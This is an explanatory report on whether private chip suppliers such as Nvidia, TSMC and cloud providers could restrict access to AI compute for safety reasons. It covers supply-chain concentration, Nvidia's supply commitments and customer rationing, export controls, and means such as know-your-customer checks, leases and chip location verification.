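# Private control of AI chip supply as a means of restricting compute for safety

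## What would it mean for chip suppliers to control access to compute for safety?

A small number of companies design, manufacture and rent out the specialised processors that advanced artificial intelligence depends on. If these companies controlled chip supply for safety, they would use their position as sellers to influence how fast AI develops, who can build or run powerful systems, or what precautions developers take. The idea belongs to compute governance, a field of policy research that treats computing power ("compute") as a point where outsiders can watch and restrict AI. Most of that research concerns control by governments, and control by companies is a separate case. Suppliers here include chip designers, chip manufacturers, memory makers and cloud providers, because each can grant or refuse compute.

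### Chips, training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor used for the arithmetic in AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. A GPU does many small calculations at once. This suits deep learning, the technique behind current AI, which consists largely of similar calculations that can run in parallel. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) estimates that leading AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as leading general-purpose processors, and 33 times as cost-effective as AI chips made with older manufacturing processes. A developer without access to the best chips could therefore still compute, but would pay many times more for each operation.

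Training produces a model by running an algorithm through a very large body of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers measure this work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single step of arithmetic. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on only a few. A supplier can hardly overlook an order for 10,000 chips, but an order for eight, which might be enough to run the model, looks like any other.

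Across all users, though, inference takes up more compute than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference makes up 90% of its workload. Suppliers who withheld chips would therefore restrict commercial services as well as research. They could do little about a single copy of a model already in the wrong hands, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte.

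### Why more compute has meant more capable models

"Scaling laws" are observed regularities that link a model's performance to the resources that go into it. Performance is usually measured by loss, which for a language model reflects how badly it predicts the next word. Loss tends to fall as a power law in training compute, roughly L = a·C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are positive constants fitted to data. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). Loss is an imperfect guide to particular skills, some of which appear suddenly, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an overall estimate of capability, which grows about linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

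Steady improvement by this route requires developers to keep multiplying their compute, and so far they have. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, compute per training run grows about fourfold a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending, mostly on bigger clusters, accounts for the rest. In February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment.

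Algorithms also improve, and chip suppliers don't control them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that takes 100,000 GPUs today would take about 1,200 in four years, using the same chips for the same length of time. At the high end, it would take about 28 in two years.

That range is too wide to settle much, but two papers help show where the gains fall. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute. It finds that better techniques have the largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured algorithmic progress depends on scale. It extrapolates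 that two innovations could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023: the transformer, which replaced an older network design, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale, so a shortage of compute might slow algorithmic progress as well. If these findings hold, supply control constrains companies at the frontier most and loses its effect much sooner on anyone content with the capabilities of a few years ago.

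### The supply chain

Six steps lead from factory equipment to a usable service:

- ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.
- Fabrication plants ("fabs"), above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, use the machines to make the processors.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that an accelerator needs.
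- In advanced packaging, TSMC and a few others bind processor and memory into one working unit.
- Nvidia, AMD, Google and other designers draw up the accelerators and order them from the fabs.
- Cloud companies install accelerators in data centres and rent them out. The largest are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google; "neoclouds" are smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

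A company's place in the supply chain limits what it can do. ASML sells to fabs and does not deal with AI developers, while cloud providers rent compute to them directly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration along the chain and found it moderate in cloud services and far higher in packaging and lithography. This is a problem for private control because the firms that nobody can replace know less about the users of compute than cloud providers do, and cloud providers have the most competitors.

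### Four forms of control and three aims

People who want suppliers to restrict compute have different aims. Some want to slow all development of the most capable ("frontier") models, so that safety measures and public institutions have time to catch up. A narrower aim is to deny compute only to dangerous users, such as a group seeking help with a biological weapon. Suppliers could also provide chips on the condition that a developer tests its models, protects them from theft or trains them with particular safety techniques.

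A supplier can use four forms of control for any of these purposes. It can limit total supply by making or releasing fewer chips. It can choose its buyers, which requires a know-your-customer check of who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. It can attach conditions to a sale, such as a promise to test models before release. Or it can meter use after delivery, releasing computing time in limited amounts and stopping if the user breaks the rules.

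| Form of control | Slowing all frontier development | Denying dangerous users | Making access depend on safe practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding down total output | Yes, for new chips | Poor: anyone who can pay still buys | No: careful and careless buyers lose alike |
| Choosing buyers | Only if the supplier refuses every frontier developer | Yes, if the supplier can identify the real user | Partly, as a single judgement at the time of sale |
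| Attaching conditions | Only if the terms cap everyone's training runs | Poor: a dangerous user can sign and cheat | Yes, if someone checks |
| Metering use | Yes, if the limits cover all frontier developers | Yes, including users who pass the first check | Yes, because the supplier can respond to a lapse |

Limiting chip output is the least targeted of these options. Sastry and colleagues discuss a government version, a "compute quota" on annual chip production. It would limit the growth of compute, but it would also raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips. Nobody could choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out, and frontier developers might well be the last to lose access because they are among the richest customers.

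An upstream firm would also have to withhold goods, because Akimitsu shows that raising the price of a minor input adds little to the cost of the final product. The percentage rise in the product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If a material makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds about 1% to that cost, whereas withholding it prevents the chip from being made.

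Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", in which a public authority buys most or all cutting-edge chips at market value and decides how quickly to release them. In their example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the other half for at least six months while it reviews the risks. Unlike a quota, the reserve could refuse unvetted buyers. Neither a quota nor a reserve would affect chips already in data centres.

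Choosing which customers to supply doesn't reduce the total amount of compute while chips are scarce, because the accelerators one customer doesn't get go to the next in the queue. This is a serious problem if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, but not if the aim is to keep compute from a terrorist group.

Barnett holds that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it, since each requires close monitoring of how chips are used. That seems right for governments that need high assurance about their rivals. It is less true of a supplier, which can ship fewer chips without monitoring anybody. But a supplier does need information about how customers use compute if it wants to meter that use or set conditions on it. Cloud providers often bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute a customer uses, but they can't tell from the quantity alone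 what the customer is doing with it.

### Where the idea came from

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang (2018) as one of the first to highlight the importance of compute for governing AI. In *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay mainly about competition law, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua examined the market structure of compute. They observed that compute comes in discrete physical units and sits in large fabs and data centres, so regulators can measure it and intervene more easily than they can with data or talent. They also mentioned agreements among companies on security features for AI chips, and warned that a badly designed agreement could shut out new entrants. Belfield later extended the argument to foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products are built on, in a workshop version of *Compute and Antitrust*.

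The best-known proposal to put conditions on chip sales came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI. In September 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that the United States should require that "any consumer of Nvidia chips signs up to at least the voluntary commitments" that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Those companies had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Reuters' *Google DeepMind co-founder calls for US to enforce AI standards* (2023) described the idea as selling chips only to buyers who agree to ethical use. Vipra and Myers West described it as selling only to firms that can demonstrate compliance, which is a much stricter condition than signing up to the commitments.

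Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*, reported that Suleyman wanted Washington, rather than Nvidia, to impose the rule, using the company as a "chokepoint", and that Nvidia declined to comment. Suleyman's own company, Inflection, had already made the White House commitments and counted Nvidia among its investors, so the rule would have been little burden to it. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he suggested that the thinking behind export controls against China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

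Vipra and Myers West, writing for the AI Now Institute, were wary of this approach. They saw the concentration of compute as a harm in itself and pointed to nondiscrimination rules, which past governments had used against monopolies over critical infrastructure. Such rules generally push a supplier to serve all customers, the opposite of what Suleyman had in mind.

### The four properties of compute

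In February 2024, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and 16 co-authors made the fullest case for governing AI through compute. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. They count decision-makers at AI companies as "policymakers", but much of what they propose assumes the authority of a state. Each of the four properties applies somewhat differently to a supplier.

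Large clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Some operators might still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there. A supplier also has a view of only its own customers.

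Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The power to exclude normally goes with possession, so a cloud provider keeps it for as long as it owns the chips, but a chip designer gives it up on delivery unless the hardware or the contract preserves some control.

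Compute is quantifiable in the sense that a supplier or regulator can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and so can set a threshold and check an order against it. Researchers' talent has no comparable unit. A compute threshold is still only a rough proxy for danger. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

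The supply chain is concentrated because few firms can do the hardest steps, and newcomers need years and billions of dollars to join them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on international agreements, concludes that a halt to chip production is feasible because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. Barnett adds that tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage over next year's compute and progressively less over chips they have already delivered.

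### How supply control differs from export controls and from a pause

Governments already restrict chips by law. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and placed strict controls on advanced manufacturing equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks export controls as the hardware-level enforcement mechanism most fully in operation, and warns that they would lose leverage if chip manufacturing became less concentrated.

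An export control binds every supplier within its legal reach, so a buyer whom Nvidia must turn away cannot simply go to AMD. When one company refuses a sale on its own initiative, competitors may make up part of the lost supply, an effect economists call leakage. The US controls sort buyers largely by country, so they treat a careful laboratory in Beijing the same as a reckless one. A supplier acting for safety would have to judge buyers by their conduct, without a court or agency to back its judgement.

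A developer's decision to pause its own work restrains only that developer. Sastry and colleagues caution that competitors need not follow. When chips are scarce, the pause may even help competitors by freeing accelerators that the developer would have rented. A supplier could prevent this by keeping those accelerators off the market, but it would lose the revenue from them.

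## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and how do they ration it today?

Nvidia comes closest to controlling the supply of AI chips. It does not manufacture them, but it decides which customers to serve first. It relies on a few suppliers, and its largest customers are trying to become less dependent on it.

### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu compares the steps of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, one squares each firm's market share and adds up the results:

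HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is firm i's market share as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Before 2023 their threshold was 2,500.

Because the index squares each firm's market share, the largest firm accounts for most of the total. In high-bandwidth memory, for example, the largest of the three makers has about 57% of the market and contributes about 3,250 of the index's 4,174 points. The remaining points imply that the other two makers each have a little over a fifth of the market.

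The table gives Akimitsu's figures for the 2025 market, compiled in July 2026. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Accelerators | 86% (one firm) | none given | – |
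| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The 86% share of accelerators, which can only be Nvidia's, is less certain than most of the other figures because it comes from analyst estimates. Akimitsu gives no index for this step because only the leading share is available. Every index in the table is a lower bound, since Akimitsu squares only the shares of named firms and leaves out the small remainder. The same method gives accelerators a minimum score of about 7,400, not far below packaging.

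Taiwan carries out 92% of the most advanced chip fabrication, but there is no figure by company. Five firms make 70% of the equipment that fabs use, and five make 90% of the silicon wafers. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. The Chinese government began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

A high concentration score doesn't prove that a firm can dictate terms. Economists whom Akimitsu cites warn that a firm may score high because it is efficient and wins customers, or because the analyst defined the market wrongly. Akimitsu replies that buyers cannot work around any of these steps. That is persuasive for EUV lithography and, for now, advanced packaging, but less so for accelerators, because several of Nvidia's customers have designed their own.

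Nvidia is also paying to ease the packaging bottleneck. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more in investment at SPIL, another packaging company. The capacity set aside for Nvidia at Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, is to grow to more than 3.5 times its present size. TSMC's 90% share may therefore shrink, which would make it less able to hold up everyone else.

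### The cloud companies' own chips

Google has the best-established alternative to Nvidia. It designs tensor processing units (TPUs), rents them to cloud customers and now also sells complete systems. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), those sales contributed to a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft has also designed an AI processor.

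Counts of accelerators sold are likely to miss some of the chips that companies build for their own data centres, since the companies need not sell them. Nvidia's share of sales can therefore overstate its share of installed compute, meaning the chips in place and running.

The share of installed compute that the hyperscalers control is harder to establish. The three largest cloud companies take 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue, but Akimitsu calls this revenue a "proxy" for installed capacity. It includes ordinary cloud services that need no accelerators and leaves out chips that companies such as Meta buy for their own use.

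Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Hyperscalers also use some of the capacity sold to this second group. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds among the group's sources of demand. If the chips that Google and others design for themselves are included, hyperscalers probably control well over half of all new accelerator capacity.

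These companies are both Nvidia's main customers and its most serious competitors. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were among the first to run racks of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, even though both companies have their own chips. Lior Prosor, a venture investor interviewed by Observer, thinks Nvidia may lose some of the inference market. On Nvidia's November earnings call, an analyst asked whether it would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, avoided the question.

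If Nvidia refused to supply chips, it would affect its customers unevenly, because some have chips of their own. Google could continue with its TPUs, though with some difficulty. A frontier developer that rents Nvidia chips from a small cloud company would have a much harder time, unless a hyperscaler took it on as a customer.

### What Nvidia has reserved

Most of the supply that the press describes Nvidia as hoarding is a right to goods that nobody has made yet. Nvidia's "supply commitments" are contracts to buy components and manufacturing capacity in the future. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026), they typically cover wafer processing and advanced packaging at TSMC, high-bandwidth memory from the memory makers, and some advance payments.

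These commitments grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed both increases mainly to memory. The next table shows when the purchases fall due. Nvidia's fiscal year 2027 ends in late January 2027, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar year 2027.

| Fiscal year in which purchases fall due | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
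|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The July column comes from Nvidia and the October column from Tom's Hardware. Almost all of the increase from July to October is in fiscal 2028, so Nvidia was mostly buying supply for the coming year.

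Nvidia appears to have reserved about as much supply as it intends to use. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if its forecast for the last quarter holds. It expects growth of around 75% the year after, which would bring revenue to about $740 billion. It also expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%, so the goods behind those sales would cost it roughly $200 billion to $208 billion. It has committed to buy $203 billion of supply that same year. The figures match so closely partly by luck, since some of these purchases will go into later products and some costs fall outside the contracts.

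Nvidia's stock of goods is far smaller. The company reported $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, up from $25.8 billion three months earlier, and said it was preparing to introduce Rubin. The goods it sold that quarter had cost it $24.1 billion, so the inventory would last about four months at that rate. This overstates the supply of chips ready for sale, because a hardware company's inventory normally includes parts and half-finished products.

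Press totals can make the reserve look larger because they add together different kinds of commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* takes its figure from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis and breaks it down into $366 billion in future commitments (including the $279 billion for supply), $56 billion in cloud agreements and data-centre leases, and $108.5 billion in guarantees. Only the guarantees are money that Nvidia would owe if a partner defaulted. For October, Tom's Hardware gives a total of $540 billion and Hardwareluxx gives $518 billion, though both report the same $390 billion for supply. Hardwareluxx adds that the total consists of contractual obligations spread over several years, and that Nvidia has not yet spent the money.

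Nvidia reserves so much capacity that it affects competitors. In an interview reported in GameStar's *Nvidia-CFO zur Speicherkrise*, Nvidia CFO Colette Kress said the company had seen the memory shortage coming. Nvidia works with all three memory makers while a chip is still being designed, and reserves capacity before prices rise on the open market.

Nvidia's size also gets it a discount. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory. That is about a fifth less than the $3.70 to $4.10 it could charge AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Nvidia has an ordinary reason to order early, because it expects to sell 75% more. But its purchasing may also deny rivals the capacity they need, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a strategy that does so.

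The commitments also carry a risk for Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, reportedly told senior colleagues in August that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory the company had promised to buy while cloud companies were looking for alternatives to its chips.

Nvidia's options for slowing AI development are therefore limited. It has few finished accelerators to hold back, so it would have to ship fewer of those it makes or order fewer parts. If it gave up some of its memory supply, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could sell that memory to Google or AMD, which would offset much of the cut. Nvidia could prevent this by buying the memory and leaving it unused, but it would then be paying for a stockpile as well as losing sales.

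### Who gets chips when there are not enough

In August 2026, Huang told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling the following year, but that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%" growth, according to Tom's Hardware. If both figures are right, Nvidia could fill about 85% of demand (1.7 divided by 2). In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, which would let it fill 87.5% if demand had not changed. The real gap may be smaller, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

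Kress said in August that the growth of the frontier laboratories "isn't limited by their technology or customer demand. It's limited by compute" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia has an incentive to say this because it sells compute, and it has also invested in some of these laboratories.

Rental prices support this, although these figures also come from Kress. She said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, which are two generations older than Rubin, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the newer Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor with no evident role in setting these prices, told Observer that cloud companies were earning more from Nvidia chips than most people had expected.

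People who use AI services may not notice any of this. According to Kress, the price of tokens, the units in which these services measure use, had fallen by nearly 60% since May.

Nvidia has not raised prices enough to eliminate the queue for its chips. It absorbed higher component costs to honour orders it had already accepted, and expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% as a result. New prices are due in fiscal 2028. Until then, a cloud company that ordered early can buy chips at the agreed price and rent them out at rates that have since risen, so a place in the queue is worth a lot of money. Nvidia therefore has influence over its customers when it assigns those places, even without a written policy.

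Nvidia may give priority to some companies that can offer it something in return. SemiAnalysis believes Nvidia informally gives preferential access to its chips to SK Group, the parent group of memory maker SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware presents this as part of the same relationship that brings Nvidia cheaper memory. The claim rests on an analyst firm's belief, not a disclosed contract, but Nvidia would have a motive because it cannot build accelerators without the memory.

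Gamers are a lower priority, at least commercially. Data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia no longer reports its sales to gamers separately, because it now counts GeForce graphics cards in a wider segment called Edge Computing. That makes it difficult to tell how much production it has moved from graphics cards to accelerators. The segment's revenue rose by 42% over the year to October, although Nvidia had said in the summer that high memory and system prices were holding back consumer PC sales.

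### Approved customers

Nvidia has come closest to choosing the final users of its chips through the AI Compute Partnership, which it announced in July 2026. Small cloud companies, known as neoclouds, must spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings, often before they have signed enough customers to borrow against. Nvidia promised to rent the capacity itself if a neocloud could not find anyone else, so that the neocloud could borrow more easily against the assured income. The first two companies it named were Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies.

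A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint describes the terms. Nvidia and the cloud company would set a base hourly rate for each GPU, high enough to cover depreciation, staff and data centre costs. Nvidia would then take half of any revenue above that rate. If the base rate were $2 an hour and the cloud company charged $3, Nvidia would receive 50 cents an hour on top of what it earned by selling the chip.

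According to people familiar with the deals, Nvidia told some cloud companies that they could rent these chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred that they split the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease it all to a large one. Some cloud companies objected that they should be free to choose their own customers.

The same people said that Nvidia paused some deals in August, less than two months after the announcement. Some employees had raised concerns about antitrust scrutiny and about how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business, but the newspaper could not establish the exact reason.

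Nvidia disputed the report. Its spokesperson said the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial, but noted that the original report had not claimed that Nvidia abandoned the programme. Both accounts can be true, since the programme could continue while some of its deals are on hold.

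Nvidia's commitments under these agreements fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October. A pause could explain the drop, but so could cloud companies finding other customers, which reduces Nvidia's obligation.

Nvidia's motive appears to have been commercial. Hyperscalers can use their own chips instead, while a small AI company that starts on Nvidia hardware is more likely to stay a customer. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's wider support for new cloud companies as an attempt to diversify its customer base and increase demand. The preference for several small tenants would also have made it harder for one developer to use a whole cluster for a frontier training run, but nobody in these reports gives that as its purpose.

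Even so, the programme is a useful precedent for supply control. Nvidia asked for a say over the cloud companies' customers. It could do so because the cloud companies needed its financial backing, though some still resisted. A cloud company with its own money, or with other chips to buy, would have had less reason to agree.

### China and Southeast Asia

In November 2026, after a change in US law, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Three people familiar with the matter said that partners such as Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The three did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

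Chinese developers had been getting round US export controls by renting Nvidia chips from cloud companies in Southeast Asia. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, new US rules required data centres that sold large amounts of computing power to these developers to obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November. The Commerce Department also placed Megaspeed, a cloud company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship controlled goods to it. Nvidia and its partners were reportedly still working out how to comply. One cloud executive complained that the government had given no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

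The reported halt sorted buyers by country, as the export controls do. It would presumably have affected both a Malaysian hospital's cloud provider and a company that rents to Chinese AI laboratories. When a supplier faces a penalty for serving the wrong customer and cannot quickly tell customers apart, its safest course is to stop supplying all of them.

Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Before anyone knew how long the halt would last, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance was reportedly considering dropping the deal. A supplier's refusal can stop a data centre by scaring off its lenders, even if the chips might still arrive later.

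Nvidia also had a lot of business at stake. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. Part of that came from sales in Taiwan and China, so the four countries account for less than the full sum. Huang had argued that the United States should keep selling chips to Chinese companies to keep them dependent on American technology. He had resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive only days before the halt became public. CNA reports little sign that his return would make Nvidia hold back from carrying out the new rules.

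Nvidia's direct sales to China are already small. Shipments of Hopper data-centre products there made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter and about 2%, or $2.4 billion, in the October quarter. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Chinese developers still rely heavily on its processors, especially in the early stages of training, so the countries through which they rent compute matter more than the direct sales suggest.

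### Refusals on safety grounds

No chip supplier in these episodes turned away a buyer because of AI safety. The reported motives were profit, access to memory and compliance with export law. The Southeast Asian halt comes closest, since US officials want to keep advanced computing power from China, but the US government chose whom to exclude and Nvidia acted under threat of penalties.

A quiet refusal to supply chips could easily escape notice. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they caution that public documents omit private deals. The reported conditions of the AI Compute Partnership became public only because people familiar with them talked to journalists. A supplier that left a customer it was worried about at the back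 of the queue would not need to give a reason.

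## By what means could a supplier refuse compute to an unsafe user?

The simplest way for a supplier to keep compute from an unsafe user is to refuse the order, but several other means work after the chips have left the factory. The table lists them in the order of a chip's path from its designer to whoever runs a model on it.

| Means | What the supplier can see | What it can stop | How fast, roughly |
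|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the sale | The buyer's identity, owners and stated purpose | Delivery of new chips | At once |
| Terms on resale and end use | What the buyer reports or an inspector finds | Later orders, if the buyer breaks the terms | Weeks to years |
| Leasing instead of selling | The same, under a contract that keeps the supplier as owner | Use of the chips, once the supplier has them back | At the end of the lease, or after a court case |
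| Withdrawing support | Requests for repairs and software | Repairs, security fixes and new features | Months |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing by themselves | – |
| Licences that expire | Which chips are due for renewal | Use of the chip at full speed | When the current licence runs out |
| Suspending a cloud account | The customer, the chips and the hours | Everything the customer runs on that cloud | Minutes |

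### Refusing the sale

Banks developed know-your-customer checks to find out who their clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts these checks to cloud companies, and its questions would suit a chip seller too. The supplier would ask for proof of incorporation, the directors' names and the identity of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the buyer or owns at least 25% of it. It would check the answers against government registries. It would also ask what the buyer wants the compute for, although that answer is hard to verify.

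But the buyer may not be the user. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

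In October 2024, a firm that takes chips apart to study them found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI product, although US export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The processor matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC quickly stopped supplying Sophgo once it knew of the match, but Huawei already had the processors.

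### Terms, leases and support

A supplier can use its contracts to forbid resale or particular uses. Nvidia licenses its software rather than selling it, and in 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to bar their use in data centres, except for blockchain work.

US export law now requires suppliers to pass some conditions on to buyers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a November 2026 rule makes suppliers that ship advanced chips without needing a licence warn the recipient that it will need a licence if it later gives Chinese and certain other foreign entities access to a large amount of computing power. A supplier could pass on safety conditions in the same way, but it would still have to discover any breach and then sue or refuse the next order. Refusal is the stronger threat while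 chips are scarce, but a buyer that already has all the chips it needs can ignore it.

Leasing gives the supplier a better legal position than selling, because it still owns the chips and can decline to renew the lease. But leasing alone doesn't let the supplier turn the chips off, so a customer that refuses to return them can keep using them during the legal dispute. Leasing would also delay the supplier's income. If Nvidia had leased out the $107.6 billion of data-centre products it sold in the October quarter, for equal payments over three years, it would have received about $9 billion for them that quarter.

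A supplier could also withdraw support, but this would take even longer to have an effect. Although accelerators need drivers, security fixes and spare parts, installed software keeps working. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip that Nvidia then refused to replace, Meta would have lost less than 1% of its chips. Withholding security fixes might also make a dangerous model easier to steal.

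### Location checks

A location check tells a supplier whether a chip is where the buyer promised to keep it. In the method Grunewald describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity cryptographically. The server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

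d = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 27 milliseconds to answer a server there. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so tampering with the connection can only make the chip look farther away.

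The weak point in verifying a chip's location is the private key the chip uses to prove its identity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and they expect reliable checks to need better protection against tampering. But the method doesn't require anyone to enter the data centre, and the owner may need to reveal only a general location.

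Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could show which country the chips were in. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to establish where chips are, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips themselves. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

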